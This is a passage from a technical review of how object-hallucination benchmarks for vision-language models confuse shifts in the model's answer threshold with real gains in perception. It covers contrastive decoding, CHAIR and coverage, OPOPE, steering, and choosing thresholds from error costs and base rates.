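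The instruction method's advantage also depends on the model. With InstructBLIP 13B, the method's shift favored the real object only 5.6% of the time, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%. AvisC, which raised hits and lowered false alarms in the benchmark's yes/no test, favored the real object at least 92% of the time in all four models. Neither Yin and colleagues nor the July 2026 follow-up tested AvisC, so their conclusions do not necessarily apply to every form of contrastive decoding.

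### Subtracting the average shift

The constant control keeps only a method's average shift, so the opposite check is to remove that shift and examine what is left. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, used this check on models that take audio. The models classified recordings of older adults describing a picture of a kitchen, labeling each speaker as cognitively healthy or impaired. The researchers switched off small sets of neurons, each about 0.5% of those in the layers they studied.

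The effect could be dramatic. In one model, Kimi-Audio, it turned 88% of the correct "healthy" answers into "impaired". To see how much of this was a change of threshold, Zhao and colleagues calculated

offset share = (average shift)² / average of the squared shifts

The offset share is 1 if every recording gets the same shift and 0 if the shifts average to zero. For the four main sets of neurons, it was between 0.61 and 0.91. After the researchers subtracted the average shift, 90% to 97% of the decisions matched those of the unmodified model. So most of the changed answers came from a moved threshold.

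Switching off these neurons reordered the recordings more than switching off random sets of the same size did, so the remaining part was not pure noise. For two of the four sets, the AUC fell by 0.040 and 0.059. Subtracting a constant can't hide or reverse these losses.

A rough version of the same calculation, using the averages published for contrastive decoding, gives an offset share of at most 28% for the visual method and at most 9% for the self-introspective one. These shares are low because the shifts differ so much between yes and no answers, so subtracting the average would leave most of the shift in place. The remainder could be new evidence about the image or the original margin scaled up.

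To separate a threshold change from a better ranking, researchers can fit a straight line that predicts each question's new margin from its original one. A line with a positive slope keeps the questions in the same order, so it has the same effect as moving the threshold. Only deviations from the line can improve the ranking, and they do so only if they tend to be higher for present objects than for absent ones with similar original margins.

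### Running the controls

Most of these checks need only the margins from two runs on the same questions.

1. Run the unmodified model with greedy decoding, using the same prompt and readout as for the new method, and save both sets of margins.
2. Add a constant to the original margins so that the unmodified model says yes as often as the new method. Compare accuracy, hits and false alarms.
3. Choose the best threshold for each of the two on one set of photographs, then compare them on another.
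4. Fit the line from the old margins to the new ones, and test whether the deviations are higher for present objects.
5. Shuffle the method's shifts among questions with similar original margins and the same yes/no wording. If accuracy stays the same, the match between shift and image did not matter.
6. Repeat the comparison on questions where the unmodified model leans the other way.

For methods that return only text, the added prompt is the easiest substitute for the constant. Its wording may need adjusting, preferably on separate photographs, until the yes-rates match.

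## Checking whether the gain appears in free descriptions

Captions offer another check on a POPE gain. Adding a constant to the yes/no margin does not change a model's captions, because they contain no yes/no answer. If a method improved the model's visual perception, the captions should mention fewer absent objects, but they may not change at all if it only moved the yes/no threshold.

A real improvement on POPE can also fail to carry over to captions, because the tasks differ. A POPE question names the object, and the model answers with one word. In a caption, the model must produce the object names itself, and each word depends on the ones before it, so mentioning a couch makes a later mention of a chair more likely.

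### What CHAIR counts and what it leaves out

CHAIR-I is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, and CHAIR-S is the share of captions that contain a hallucinated object. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), which introduced both metrics, computed CHAIR-S over sentences instead of captions. Captioning systems usually wrote a single sentence then, but current models write several. CHAIR-S is now usually computed over whole captions, as in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026). If one sentence in a five-sentence caption contains a hallucinated object, CHAIR-S for that caption is 20% by the 2018 definition and 100% by the current one.

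Neither rate counts omissions. The invented dining room from earlier contains a chair, a table, a cup and a spoon, but no fork. The caption "a table with a chair, a cup and a fork" has a CHAIR-I of 25% and counts as hallucinated. The shorter caption "a table with a chair" scores 0 on both rates, although the model that wrote it may be no better at recognizing objects.

So captions have their own version of answer bias, which is how sure a model must be before it mentions something. To detect it, researchers need to report coverage (also called hit rate or recall), the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions. Coverage is 75% for the first caption and 50% for the second.

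Cutting captions short greatly lowers CHAIR scores. Dastmalchi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals*, limited captions to 64 tokens and measured a CHAIR-S of 20.4% for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding. Two other 2026 studies with limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens found 46.6% and 50.0%. Chen and colleagues note in their paper on HALC that hallucinations tend to come late in a description, so a short limit removes many of them. CHAIR scores are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same limit.

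### Contrastive decoding in captions

Yin and colleagues tested contrastive decoding on captioning and other tasks besides POPE. They do not name the model behind these results, but it is probably LLaVA-1.5-7B, which they used for most of their analysis. NoCaps tests captions that include objects outside COCO's categories, and LLaVA-Bench tests open-ended answers. Lower scores are better for CHAIR, and higher scores are better for the rest.

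| Decoding | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | NoCaps | LLaVA-Bench | MME perception | MME cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 21.6 | 7.2 | 83.8 | 65.7 | 1,475 | 350 |
| Greedy, visual contrastive | 25.4 | 8.1 | 81.2 | 64.6 | 1,390 | 295 |
| Greedy, self-introspective | 24.9 | 7.5 | 81.9 | 64.9 | 1,396 | 304 |
| Sampling | 23.2 | 7.7 | 81.4 | 64.3 | 1,282 | 287 |
| Sampling, constraint only | 22.4 | 7.4 | 83.1 | 65.3 | 1,392 | 303 |
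| Sampling, visual contrastive | 25.8 | 8.3 | 80.9 | 64.2 | 1,362 | 279 |
| Sampling, self-introspective | 25.2 | 7.9 | 81.2 | 64.5 | 1,365 | 284 |

With greedy decoding, both contrastive methods did worse on every test than using neither. With sampling, they raised the MME perception score, but by less than the plausibility constraint alone did, and both CHAIR rates got worse.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026) repeated the comparison on 500 COCO images with three models, two of them newer. Each cell gives CHAIR-S, then CHAIR-I. The contrastive rows show results with sampling and the constraint.

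| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 / 17.3 | 31.2 / 10.4 | 33.5 / 9.1 |
| Sampling, constraint only | 53.4 / 16.3 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 29.7 / 8.4 |
| Visual contrastive | 57.2 / 17.4 | 28.8 / 8.9 | 33.5 / 9.5 |
| Self-introspective | 51.8 / 15.0 | 29.6 / 9.9 | 33.2 / 9.3 |
| Greedy | 50.0 / 13.9 | 22.8 / 7.3 | 29.4 / 8.1 |

Greedy decoding had the lowest hallucination rates on all three models. On the two newer models, the constraint alone closed more than 90% of the gap in CHAIR-S between sampling and greedy decoding, and adding a contrastive step made the results worse. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, Self-Introspective Decoding did better than the constraint alone.

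Neither study reports coverage, so greedy captions could score better partly because they mention less. The July study's LLaVA-Bench scores make this less likely, because a language model rated the greedy answers 3 to 10 points above the sampled ones for all three models.

The researchers also replaced the contrastive adjustments with random noise of the same average and spread, and kept the constraint. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, noise matched to the visual method gave a CHAIR-S of 51.4%, compared with 57.2% for the method itself. Noise matched to the self-introspective method gave 51.5%, compared with 51.8%. Random noise contains no information about the image and did no worse than the adjustments, so these CHAIR scores are no evidence that the adjustments contain such information. The scores also don't show that noise helps, because its 2-point improvement over the constraint alone is smaller than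 the margin of error, which is about 4.4 points for a single rate near 50% with 500 captions.

The adjustments themselves give more mixed evidence. Among the object words that ended up in captions, every method had raised the scores of hallucinated words more often than it had lowered them. This comparison is biased against the methods, because a word whose score they lowered far enough never appears in a caption. An appendix instead covers the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step. Among these, Self-Introspective Decoding favored real objects over hallucinated ones in all three models, with average adjustments of +0.51 against −0.19 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, +0.57 against +0.23 for Qwen2.5-VL and +1.08 against +0.43 for InternVL3.

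The paper counts only the first of these as the intended pattern, because in the other two models most words of both kinds went up. But raising every candidate's score by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, so only the difference between the two kinds matters. The visual method showed almost no difference in any model. As with the yes/no margins, some of the self-introspective method's advantage may come from widening score gaps that already favored real objects.

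### Six methods, with coverage reported

Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, measured coverage alongside hallucination. They use the term "risk suppression" for methods that lower hallucination by making the model commit to less. They tested six methods on the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP:

- Visual contrastive decoding and M3ID are both contrastive methods.
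- AGLA adds scores from a masked copy of the image that keeps the parts relevant to the prompt.
- CAAC evens out the model's attention to the image.
- CEI feeds a summary of the context into one of the model's layers.
- AFTER shifts the model's activations towards those it has when it reads a text description in place of the image.

CAAC and CEI are the team's own earlier methods. The unmodified models used greedy decoding.

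Their first test had the models describe 500 COCO images. Each cell gives CHAIR-S and then recall, both in percent.

| Method | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 / 64.7 | 46.6 / 79.6 | 50.8 / 75.7 |
| Visual contrastive | 42.6 / 69.9 | 53.8 / 80.0 | 59.2 / 74.8 |
| M3ID | 40.8 / 65.2 | 56.2 / 82.2 | 69.8 / 74.0 |
| AGLA | 29.6 / 59.4 | 55.2 / 78.2 | 51.0 / 72.4 |
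| CAAC | 30.0 / 64.8 | 38.2 / 74.4 | 38.6 / 72.8 |
| CEI | 30.6 / 64.5 | 31.0 / 68.6 | 30.4 / 69.2 |
| AFTER | 25.8 / 62.9 | 39.6 / 76.5 | 30.6 / 69.4 |

The second test, AMBER, has 1,004 images with detailed lists of their contents. Each AMBER cell gives Hal, a hallucination rate that also counts wrong attributes and relations, followed by Cover, the share of listed objects that the description mentions.

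| Method | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 / 61.1 | 31.3 / 48.7 | 38.2 / 54.1 |
| Visual contrastive | 59.2 / 63.6 | 44.0 / 51.0 | 43.1 / 54.3 |
| M3ID | 61.3 / 60.4 | 43.5 / 56.9 | 46.2 / 51.1 |
| AGLA | 50.3 / 59.9 | 36.7 / 51.0 | 35.1 / 54.0 |
| CAAC | 48.2 / 60.5 | 23.0 / 48.3 | 34.4 / 51.6 |
| CEI | 51.1 / 60.7 | 25.7 / 47.3 | 29.4 / 51.8 |
| AFTER | 35.6 / 58.7 | 30.3 / 51.4 | 27.6 / 51.9 |

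Across both tests, hallucination fell in 19 of the 36 combinations of method and model, and coverage fell in 17 of those 19. CEI lowered coverage in every case, most of all on LLaVA-1.5, where it cut hallucinated captions by a third and recall by 11 points. AGLA, CAAC and AFTER each lowered coverage in five of six cases. The two contrastive methods raised hallucination in every case. Visual contrastive decoding usually raised coverage as well, which resembles its effect on POPE, where it pushes models towards answering yes.

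One exception is CAAC on LLaVA-NeXT, where CHAIR-S fell by 3 points and recall rose by 0.1. The other is AFTER on LLaVA-1.5 in the AMBER test, but AFTER's training used AMBER data, so that result is not independent. AGLA's results should also be read with caution, because its code samples words by default and the baseline did not.

Fazli and colleagues report correlations of 0.73 and 0.70 between hallucination and coverage for LLaVA-NeXT. Each is based on seven data points, too few to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. More importantly, a loss of coverage does not prove that a method achieved nothing else. On AMBER, CAAC lowered LLaVA-1.5's Hal by 8.3 points and its Cover by only 0.4.

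CHAIR-I, the share of object mentions that are hallucinated, would stay about the same if a model dropped mentions at random. With CEI on LLaVA-1.5, it fell from 14.8% to 9.5%, so the dropped mentions were wrong more often than average. But a stricter threshold for mentioning objects would have the same effect. A fair control would be to delete the least probable object mentions from the unmodified model's captions until coverage matched the new method's, and then compare hallucination rates.

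Caption length is a poor measure of coverage. AFTER lengthened LLaVA-NeXT's captions from an average of 173 tokens to 216, but recall fell. CEI shortened them to 140 tokens with almost no change in recall.

The third test measured general ability with MMStar, which has 1,500 multiple-choice questions on perception, reasoning, science and mathematics. Its designers removed questions that a model could answer without the image. The table gives overall accuracy.

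| Method | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6% | 32.8% | 32.0% |
| Visual contrastive | 35.2% | 32.7% | 28.5% |
| M3ID | 33.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| AGLA | 32.9% | 31.3% | 33.8% |
| CAAC | 33.5% | 32.5% | 29.9% |
| CEI | 33.7% | 31.4% | 28.3% |
| AFTER | 33.1% | 32.4% | 33.1% |

No method improved more than one model. Fine-grained perception, where better vision should help most, got worse in 14 of 18 cases. Most differences are small compared with the margin of error, which is about 2.4 points for a single score. Guessing among four options already gives 25%. For these models, MMStar can detect a large loss, such as CEI's 3.7-point drop on InstructBLIP, but it could easily miss a modest gain.

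### APASI: better captions, lower POPE scores

Improvements in captions can also fail to appear on POPE. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces APASI, a preference-training method. The model first describes an image, then rewrites some of the sentences without seeing the image, describing absent objects that often occur alongside the real ones. Training teaches the model to prefer its original description to the corrupted one.

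The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the last column, the prompt told the model to describe the image before answering POPE's questions.

| Version | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | POPE F1 | POPE F1, description first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 51.0 | 13.7 | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| APASI, basic | 38.1 | 9.2 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| APASI, three rounds | 31.7 | 7.2 | 85.0 | 87.0 |
| APASI, more images | 23.2 | 5.1 | 85.0 | 87.4 |

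With the largest training set, the share of captions with a hallucinated object (CHAIR-S) fell by more than half, while F1 on POPE fell by 0.9 points. The two measures diverge more for RLAIF-V, another preference-training method in the comparison, which has a CHAIR-S of 20.8 and a POPE F1 of only 78.9. Anyone judging by POPE alone would have rejected both methods despite their results on captions.

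Lu and colleagues explain the drop in F1 on POPE by saying that their training does not directly target yes/no answers. When the model described the image before answering, the trained versions beat the baseline by at most half a point. Answer bias could also explain the drop, because a yes-rate about 6 points lower would produce it at the same accuracy, but the paper doesn't report yes-rates. On AMBER's yes/no questions, F1 rose from 74.7 to between 85.7 and 86.7, so the conflict is with POPE and not with yes/no questions in general.

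The main results do not include coverage, so APASI may have simply taught the model to mention fewer objects. The corrupted descriptions contain extra absent objects, and the model could avoid resembling them by naming less. One experiment suggests that the model learned more than this. CHAIR-S fell to 38.1 when the corrupted sentences described likely absent objects, but only to 44.4 when they described random ones. If the model had only become more cautious, the choice of objects should have mattered less.

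### OPOPE and the reward for saying less

Chen and colleagues proposed offline POPE, or OPOPE, as a compromise between the two kinds of test. The model describes the image, and the evaluator checks whether the description mentions each object POPE would have asked about. A mention counts as a yes and an omission as a no.

An omission does not prove that the model missed the object, so Chen and colleagues gave recall little weight. They replaced F1 with the F-beta score,

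F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

with β = 0.2. On a balanced test, with H as the share of present objects mentioned and F as the share of absent ones, this becomes

score = 1.04H / (H + F + 0.04)

One false mention lowers this score as much as 25 omissions do. On the random split, unmodified LLaVA-1.5 scored 93.1 although its captions mentioned only 45.7% of the objects present.

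By the same reasoning as for F1, mentioning an object raises the score only if the probability that the object is present exceeds the current score divided by 1.04. At a score of 93.1, a model does better to leave out any object whose probability of being present is below about 90%.

On the adversarial split, LLaVA-1.5 mentioned 45.7% of the present objects and 7.3% of the absent ones, for a score of 83.4. If it mentioned only 30% of the present objects and 2% of the absent ones, its score would rise to 86.7, but its accuracy would fall from 69.2% to 64.0%.

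This has happened in published results. Dastmalchi and colleagues still used OPOPE in 2026 to test CIPHER, a method that removes directions linked to hallucination from the model's internal states. To find these directions, they edited images so that the original captions no longer fit. Their main table omits recall, but on a balanced test it follows from accuracy and precision:

H = precision × (2 × accuracy − 1) / (2 × precision − 1)

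The last two columns below use this formula for LLaVA-1.5. They are approximate because the published figures are averages over the three splits.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | F-beta | Present objects mentioned | Absent objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 92.0% | 90.5 | 63.9% | 5.6% |
| HALC | 77.9% | 93.2% | 91.3 | 60.2% | 4.4% |
| CIPHER | 80.1% | 93.7% | 92.1 | 64.4% | 4.3% |

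HALC raised F-beta but lowered accuracy, because it dropped about three correct mentions for every false one it avoided. CIPHER reduced false mentions by about as much without losing coverage. This result is better evidence for CIPHER than its F-beta score, because F-beta improved for both methods.

### Objects outside CHAIR's list

CHAIR recognizes only COCO's 80 object categories and uses a fixed list of synonyms to match other wordings to them. It misses hallucinated objects outside these categories and ignores wrong colors, numbers and positions. Using only COCO's object labels or only its human-written captions as the reference made some correct mentions look like hallucinations, so the 2018 paper checked generated captions against both.

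An example from Lu and colleagues shows how much CHAIR can miss. The unmodified LLaVA-1.5 described a photograph of a black cat on a couch and wrongly added a dining table, a chair and some books, all COCO categories. After APASI training, the model mentioned the cat, the couch, a window and several pillows. COCO has no category for windows or pillows, so CHAIR would give this caption the same score whether or not they were in the photograph.

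## When correcting the bias is worth doing in itself

If a model wrongly tells a blind person that there is a handrail, they may reach for it whether the model misjudged the picture or just said yes too readily. A change that prevents the false yes helps in both cases, so several papers treat the lean towards yes as a fault in its own right. *CAST* describes it as the main form of object hallucination in vision-language models, and Chan and colleagues judged their attention changes by how well they suppressed it.

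It is reasonable to consider correcting the bias worthwhile in itself, because a badly placed threshold wastes evidence that the model already has. But shifting the threshold always trades one kind of error for the other, so whether it helps depends on how common the objects are and how harmful each kind of error is.

### Energy-Guided Decoding and the yes-ratio gap

Liu and colleagues explicitly target the yes-rate. They report the yes-ratio gap, the distance between the yes-rate and 50%, and treat a smaller gap as a sign of a less biased model.

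Their method, Energy-Guided Decoding, applies the model's final step to the internal state after every layer, which gives a full set of word scores for each one. It then calculates an energy for each layer:

energy = −log Σ exp(score of each word)

The method takes the answer from the layer with the lowest energy, on the theory that its scores are the most reliable. It needs no training and no second run of the model. It mostly picks the second-to-last layer, so the method is largely equivalent to reading the answer one layer early.

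Averaged across three models and all of POPE's questions, accuracy was 4.82 points higher than with greedy decoding, and the gap was 8.81 points smaller. The table gives some of the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, before and after. The false-alarm rates, d′ (sensitivity) and c (criterion) are calculated from the published figures.

| Questions | Accuracy | Yes-ratio gap | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
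|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random | 89.4% → 87.5% | 0.4 → 9.3 | 89.0% → 78.2% | 10.3% → 3.2% | 2.49 → 2.63 | +0.02 → +0.54 |
| COCO adversarial | 79.1% → 82.9% | 9.8 → 4.8 | 88.9% → 78.1% | 30.7% → 12.3% | 1.72 → 1.94 | −0.36 → +0.19 |
| GQA random | 85.8% → 89.4% | 10.2 → 1.6 | 96.0% → 87.7% | 24.5% → 9.0% | 2.44 → 2.50 | −0.53 → +0.09 |
| GQA adversarial | 69.4% → 79.6% | 26.6 → 8.1 | 96.0% → 87.7% | 57.1% → 28.5% | 1.57 → 1.73 | −0.97 → −0.30 |

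The method halved the false alarms on the adversarial GQA questions, a large practical benefit for anyone harmed by a false "yes". On the random COCO questions, the model had almost no bias to begin with. The method biased it towards "no", and accuracy fell.

d′ rose on all nine sets of questions, but only by 0.03 to 0.21. Because the two distributions have unequal spreads, a stricter threshold would also raise it. With the slope of 0.77 estimated earlier for this model on COCO, a threshold shift to the same false-alarm rate on the adversarial GQA questions would give a hit rate of about 88.0%, compared with the method's 87.7%. On all nine sets, the method's hit rate is within about 2 points of this estimate, and on seven it is slightly below. For LLaVA-1.5, the method therefore looks like a stricter threshold.

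The results for mPLUG-Owl2 are more promising. On the random COCO questions, its false-alarm rate fell from 26.3% to 3.5% and its hit rate from 92.9% to 78.9%, which raises d′ from 2.10 to 2.62. With a slope of 0.77, a threshold shift alone would have left a hit rate of only about 71%. Either the method improved the model's sensitivity on COCO, or the model's evidence has much more unequal spreads than LLaVA-1.5's. The model's final-layer margins would show which explanation is correct. On the adversarial GQA questions, d′ rose only from 1.48 to 1.57.

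For LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 17.8% to 12.2%, but the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated rose from 5.4% to 9.4%. Both changes could happen if the captions mentioned fewer objects overall, but Liu and colleagues do not report coverage.

### Choosing a threshold from costs and frequencies

Suppose the evidence in a photograph gives an object a probability q of being present. Saying yes then has an expected cost of (1 − q) × the cost of a false alarm, and saying no has an expected cost of q × the cost of a miss. Yes is the better answer when

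q / (1 − q) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

By Bayes' theorem, q / (1 − q) equals the odds that the object is present before anyone looks at the photograph, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the object is present than if it is absent. The rule is therefore to say yes when

likelihood ratio > (chance absent × cost of a false alarm) / (chance present × cost of a miss)

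With equal costs, the right-hand side is 1 on a balanced test. If only 5% of the objects people ask about are present, it is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the model should answer yes only on much stronger evidence.

If both distributions are normal with equal spread, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of the right-hand side divided by d′. With a d′ of 2 and a ratio of 19, this gives c = 1.47. At this criterion, the model finds only 32% of the present objects, with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the two factors cancel and the best criterion returns to the midpoint, with 84% hits and 16% false alarms.

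The next table shows how much the mix of questions matters. It applies the rates that Yin and colleagues found for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's random COCO questions to 10,000 questions, of which 500 are about objects that are present. The rates are 76.3% hits and 2.1% false alarms without visual contrastive decoding, and 85.0% and 7.8% with it.

| | Unmodified model | Visual contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
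| Accuracy on the balanced test | 87.1% | 88.6% |
| Present objects found, out of 500 | 382 | 425 |
| False alarms, out of 9,500 | 200 | 741 |
| Precision | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy with 5% present | 96.8% | 91.8% |

Almost two thirds of the yes answers from the method that scores best on the balanced test are wrong here. Its accuracy is below the 95% that a program would get by always answering no. It finds about 43 more objects but raises about 540 more false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss is more than 12 times as bad as a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, it is the better choice only when at least 40% of the objects asked about are present.

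The false-alarm rate in practice also depends on which absent objects people ask about. On POPE's adversarial split, the unmodified model's false-alarm rate was 9.0%, which would lower its precision to 0.31 if 5% of the objects asked about were present.

A threshold tuned on a 50/50 benchmark, or a target yes-rate of 50%, may therefore not suit a given use. If 5% of the objects asked about are present, a perfect model answers yes 5% of the time and has a yes-ratio gap of 45 points.

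### Steering a model that assesses earthquake damage

In some tasks, a bias towards no is more dangerous than a bias towards yes. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) studied a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that grades buildings after an earthquake as green, yellow or red, where red means unsafe. Of the 65 test buildings, 37 were unsafe. The model graded only ten of these red, and none of the other 28. Its c was +1.354 and its d′ was 1.521.

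Giving the model a correct description of the damage in place of its own raised d′ to 2.416 but did not remove its bias against calling buildings unsafe. The criterion c was still +0.907, and the model missed 38% of the unsafe buildings.

Zhou tried to make the model more cautious by steering it with a representation of fear. The method averages the model's internal states over photographs of frightening scenes, excluding disasters and damaged buildings, and subtracts the average for neutral scenes. It then adds half this difference to the states in three late layers while the model assesses a building. Red grades rose from 10 to 38, of which 28 were right. Subtracting the difference instead removed all red grades. A random change of the same size raised the hit rate by only 5 points, which could be due to chance.

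The criterion moved to −0.161, so the model went from a strong bias against red grades to a nearly neutral threshold. Sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.52 to 1.028, but this drop is uncertain. The unmodified model had no false alarms, so its d′ depends on the log-linear correction. A single wrong red grade would have lowered it to 1.03, about the same as with steering.

Finding 18 more unsafe buildings is probably worth ten false alarms, since people may move back into a building that wrongly passes. The balance would be different in an area with little damage. If 5% of the buildings were unsafe, the same rates would produce about 14 extra false alarms for each extra unsafe building found. Zhou also concludes that the threshold should depend on the harm from each kind of error, the share of unsafe buildings and the capacity for human review.

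An alternative to steering is to lower the threshold on the model's own probability for red. With the same 38 red grades as steering, this gave a d′ of only 0.529, which Zhou presents as the practical case for steering. The figures imply 25 right and 13 wrong red grades, compared with 28 and 10 with steering. A difference of three buildings in each group is too small to show which method is better.

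### Steering when language models act

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* covers text-only models that must decide whether to act, for example by calling a tool. Two of them, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same balanced accuracy on one benchmark (0.65 and 0.64). But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have, so the two models need opposite corrections.

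The researchers steered models with a direction derived from the models' own yes and no answers. They then trained four models to imitate their steered versions, to build the new threshold into their weights. Across six other benchmarks, c moved towards acting in all 23 comparisons. AUROC, available for five of these benchmarks, changed by at most 0.02.

Accuracy changed as the models' initial biases would predict. For the two models with the most detailed results, balanced accuracy generally rose by up to about 5 points where they had been too reluctant to act. Where a model had been too ready to act, accuracy fell by up to 4 points or stayed within its margin of error, apart from one drop of about 10 points. Training on the correct answers raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points on the original kind of question. That training increased sensitivity, but the gain did not carry over to the other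 benchmarks.

Steering five models towards acting, regardless of their starting points, lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of 25 comparisons. When the researchers chose the direction and strength from 50 labelled examples per benchmark, balanced accuracy fell in only one comparison. Where the benchmark had a fixed answer word, adding a constant to that word's score worked as well as steering in 19 of 20 cases.

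Correcting the threshold on yes/no questions may also change less than it appears to. When the researchers reversed the wording, for example to "Is using the tool a mistake?", most of the shift reversed too, because the models had mainly learned to prefer the word "yes". In two models, part of the shift carried over to tasks without a yes/no answer, where a preference for "yes" could not fully explain it.

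### Warnings against misinformation

In *Beyond Belief*, most of the interventions against misinformation moved the criterion more than AUROC when models rated how credible a text was, but there were exceptions. On Gemma-2-27B, examples of fact-checked false claims raised AUROC by 0.072, while examples written by a language model lowered it by 0.072. On GPT-OSS-20B, a general instruction to be sceptical raised AUROC by 0.094.

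These AUROC values measure how well the models separated generated texts from official information, not how well they detect falsehoods. Two people checked 150 of the generated texts and judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, eight misleading and none clearly false.

The study also tested actions, using 196 genuine notices and 196 false ones that called for something harmful, such as a payment. The table shows how often three models complied, before and after a simple warning.

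| Model | False notices | Genuine notices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

For Gemini, the warning prevented 22 harmful actions per 100 false notices and 41 legitimate ones per 100 genuine notices. If false and genuine notices were equally common, the warning would be worthwhile only if a harmful action were at least 1.9 times as bad as a missed legitimate one. If 5% of notices were false, a harmful action would have to be about 35 times as bad.

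The warning also helped the models' credibility ratings better separate these false notices from the genuine ones. This was true even for Qwen3-14B, which hardly changed its behavior, so a better AUROC for judgements does not guarantee better decisions.

### Cheap and costly corrections

The simplest correction is to choose a threshold on separate labelled photographs and report it with the results. The hit and false-alarm rates at each threshold don't depend on how common the objects are, as long as the kinds of images and questions stay the same. Developers can therefore measure these rates on a balanced set, then choose the threshold with the lowest expected loss for their own mix of questions. This correction is often a strong baseline. On POPE's COCO questions, a single constant beat every contrastive method in the July 2026 study.

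Two other corrections need no labels. Contextual calibration estimates a model's bias toward yes or no by giving it an input without content, such as a blank image, and then adjusts the scores so that this input favors neither answer. Applying the same adjustment to every question only moves the threshold. If the adjustment is estimated separately for each question, it can also remove biases tied to the wording, which may improve the ranking. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier method, VDD, that learns such a correction from runs without an image and then adds a contrastive step.

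Batch calibration estimates the answer bias from the average scores over many unlabelled questions and subtracts it. The centring step in the audio-visual method of Ra and colleagues is similar. Subtracting the average is sensible when about half of the right answers are yes, but it can fail badly otherwise. Suppose a model has a d′ of 2, its margins are equally spread for present and absent objects, and 5% of the objects are present. The average margin is then close to the average for absent objects, so after subtracting it the model would answer yes to 46% of the questions about absent objects.

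Models may not correctly use information about how common the objects are, although giving it to them seems even easier. In *Represented but misread*, raising the stated share of AI-written texts from 20% to 80% multiplied the prior odds by 16, so an ideal observer would have shifted the log-odds of every answer by ln 16, or 2.77. Six models that had only been pretrained shifted by just 0.18 to 1.40. After further training, five of the six shifted far too much, by 3.67 to 10.93. The shift also depended on the prompt's wording. For Gemma 3 4B, it was 10.65 when the prompt named the share of AI texts first and 5.61 when it named the share of human texts first. Adding the correction directly to the margin avoids this problem.

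Changing the temperature, which sets how randomly a model chooses its words, is also an imperfect way to correct the bias. In people, rewards and penalties move the criterion without changing sensitivity. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* tested whether temperature does the same in language models and found that it changed both the criterion and sensitivity.

Methods that take more work sometimes achieve little more than these corrections could. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) describes preference training that checks the quality of the training pairs and gives more weight to severe errors. One version used 8,062 pairs. On POPE's adversarial split, three trained versions raised precision from 89.92% to between 90.25% and 90.70%, while recall fell from 79.13% to between 78.07% and 78.33%, and F1 fell by about 0.3 points. These figures imply a d′ of about 2.2 both before and after training, so a slightly stricter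 threshold for answering yes would have had much the same effect on this test. The training also targets free descriptions, which a yes/no threshold cannot change, so the POPE result alone cannot show whether it was worth the effort.

If a compute-heavy method does only as well on yes/no questions as adding a constant to the answer scores, it needs another advantage to justify its use, such as producing better captions or being able to shift the answers when those scores are not available.

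### The utility-error curve

Yona and colleagues argue that many claimed reductions in hallucination only move a model along an existing trade-off between avoiding errors and keeping correct answers. For example, a model that refuses more often will make fewer errors without getting any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They want papers to show that a method keeps more correct answers than the baseline at the same error rate.

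To show this, they propose a utility-error curve. Researchers sort a model's answers by confidence and gradually withhold the least confident ones. At each step, they plot the error rate among the remaining answers against the share of the originally correct answers that the model still gives. A method that only makes the model more cautious moves it along this curve. A method that makes confidence scores better at separating right from wrong answers shifts the curve, so the model keeps more of its correct answers at the same error rate.

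For yes/no questions, the curve needs one extra control, because confidence depends on the distance between the margin and the threshold. In the invented dining room example from the start, model A answers six of the eight questions correctly with a threshold of 0. Its most confident error is the absent fork, which has a margin of +4. To avoid every error, it must withhold all answers with a margin within 4 points of the threshold, which leaves only the chair and the table.

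With the threshold at 1.5, the same model answers seven questions correctly. The fork is now only 2.5 points from the threshold, so the model can avoid every error and still answer correctly about the chair, the table and the bus. The curve has improved although the margins, and therefore the AUROC, have not changed. A fair comparison would first give the baseline a well-placed threshold.

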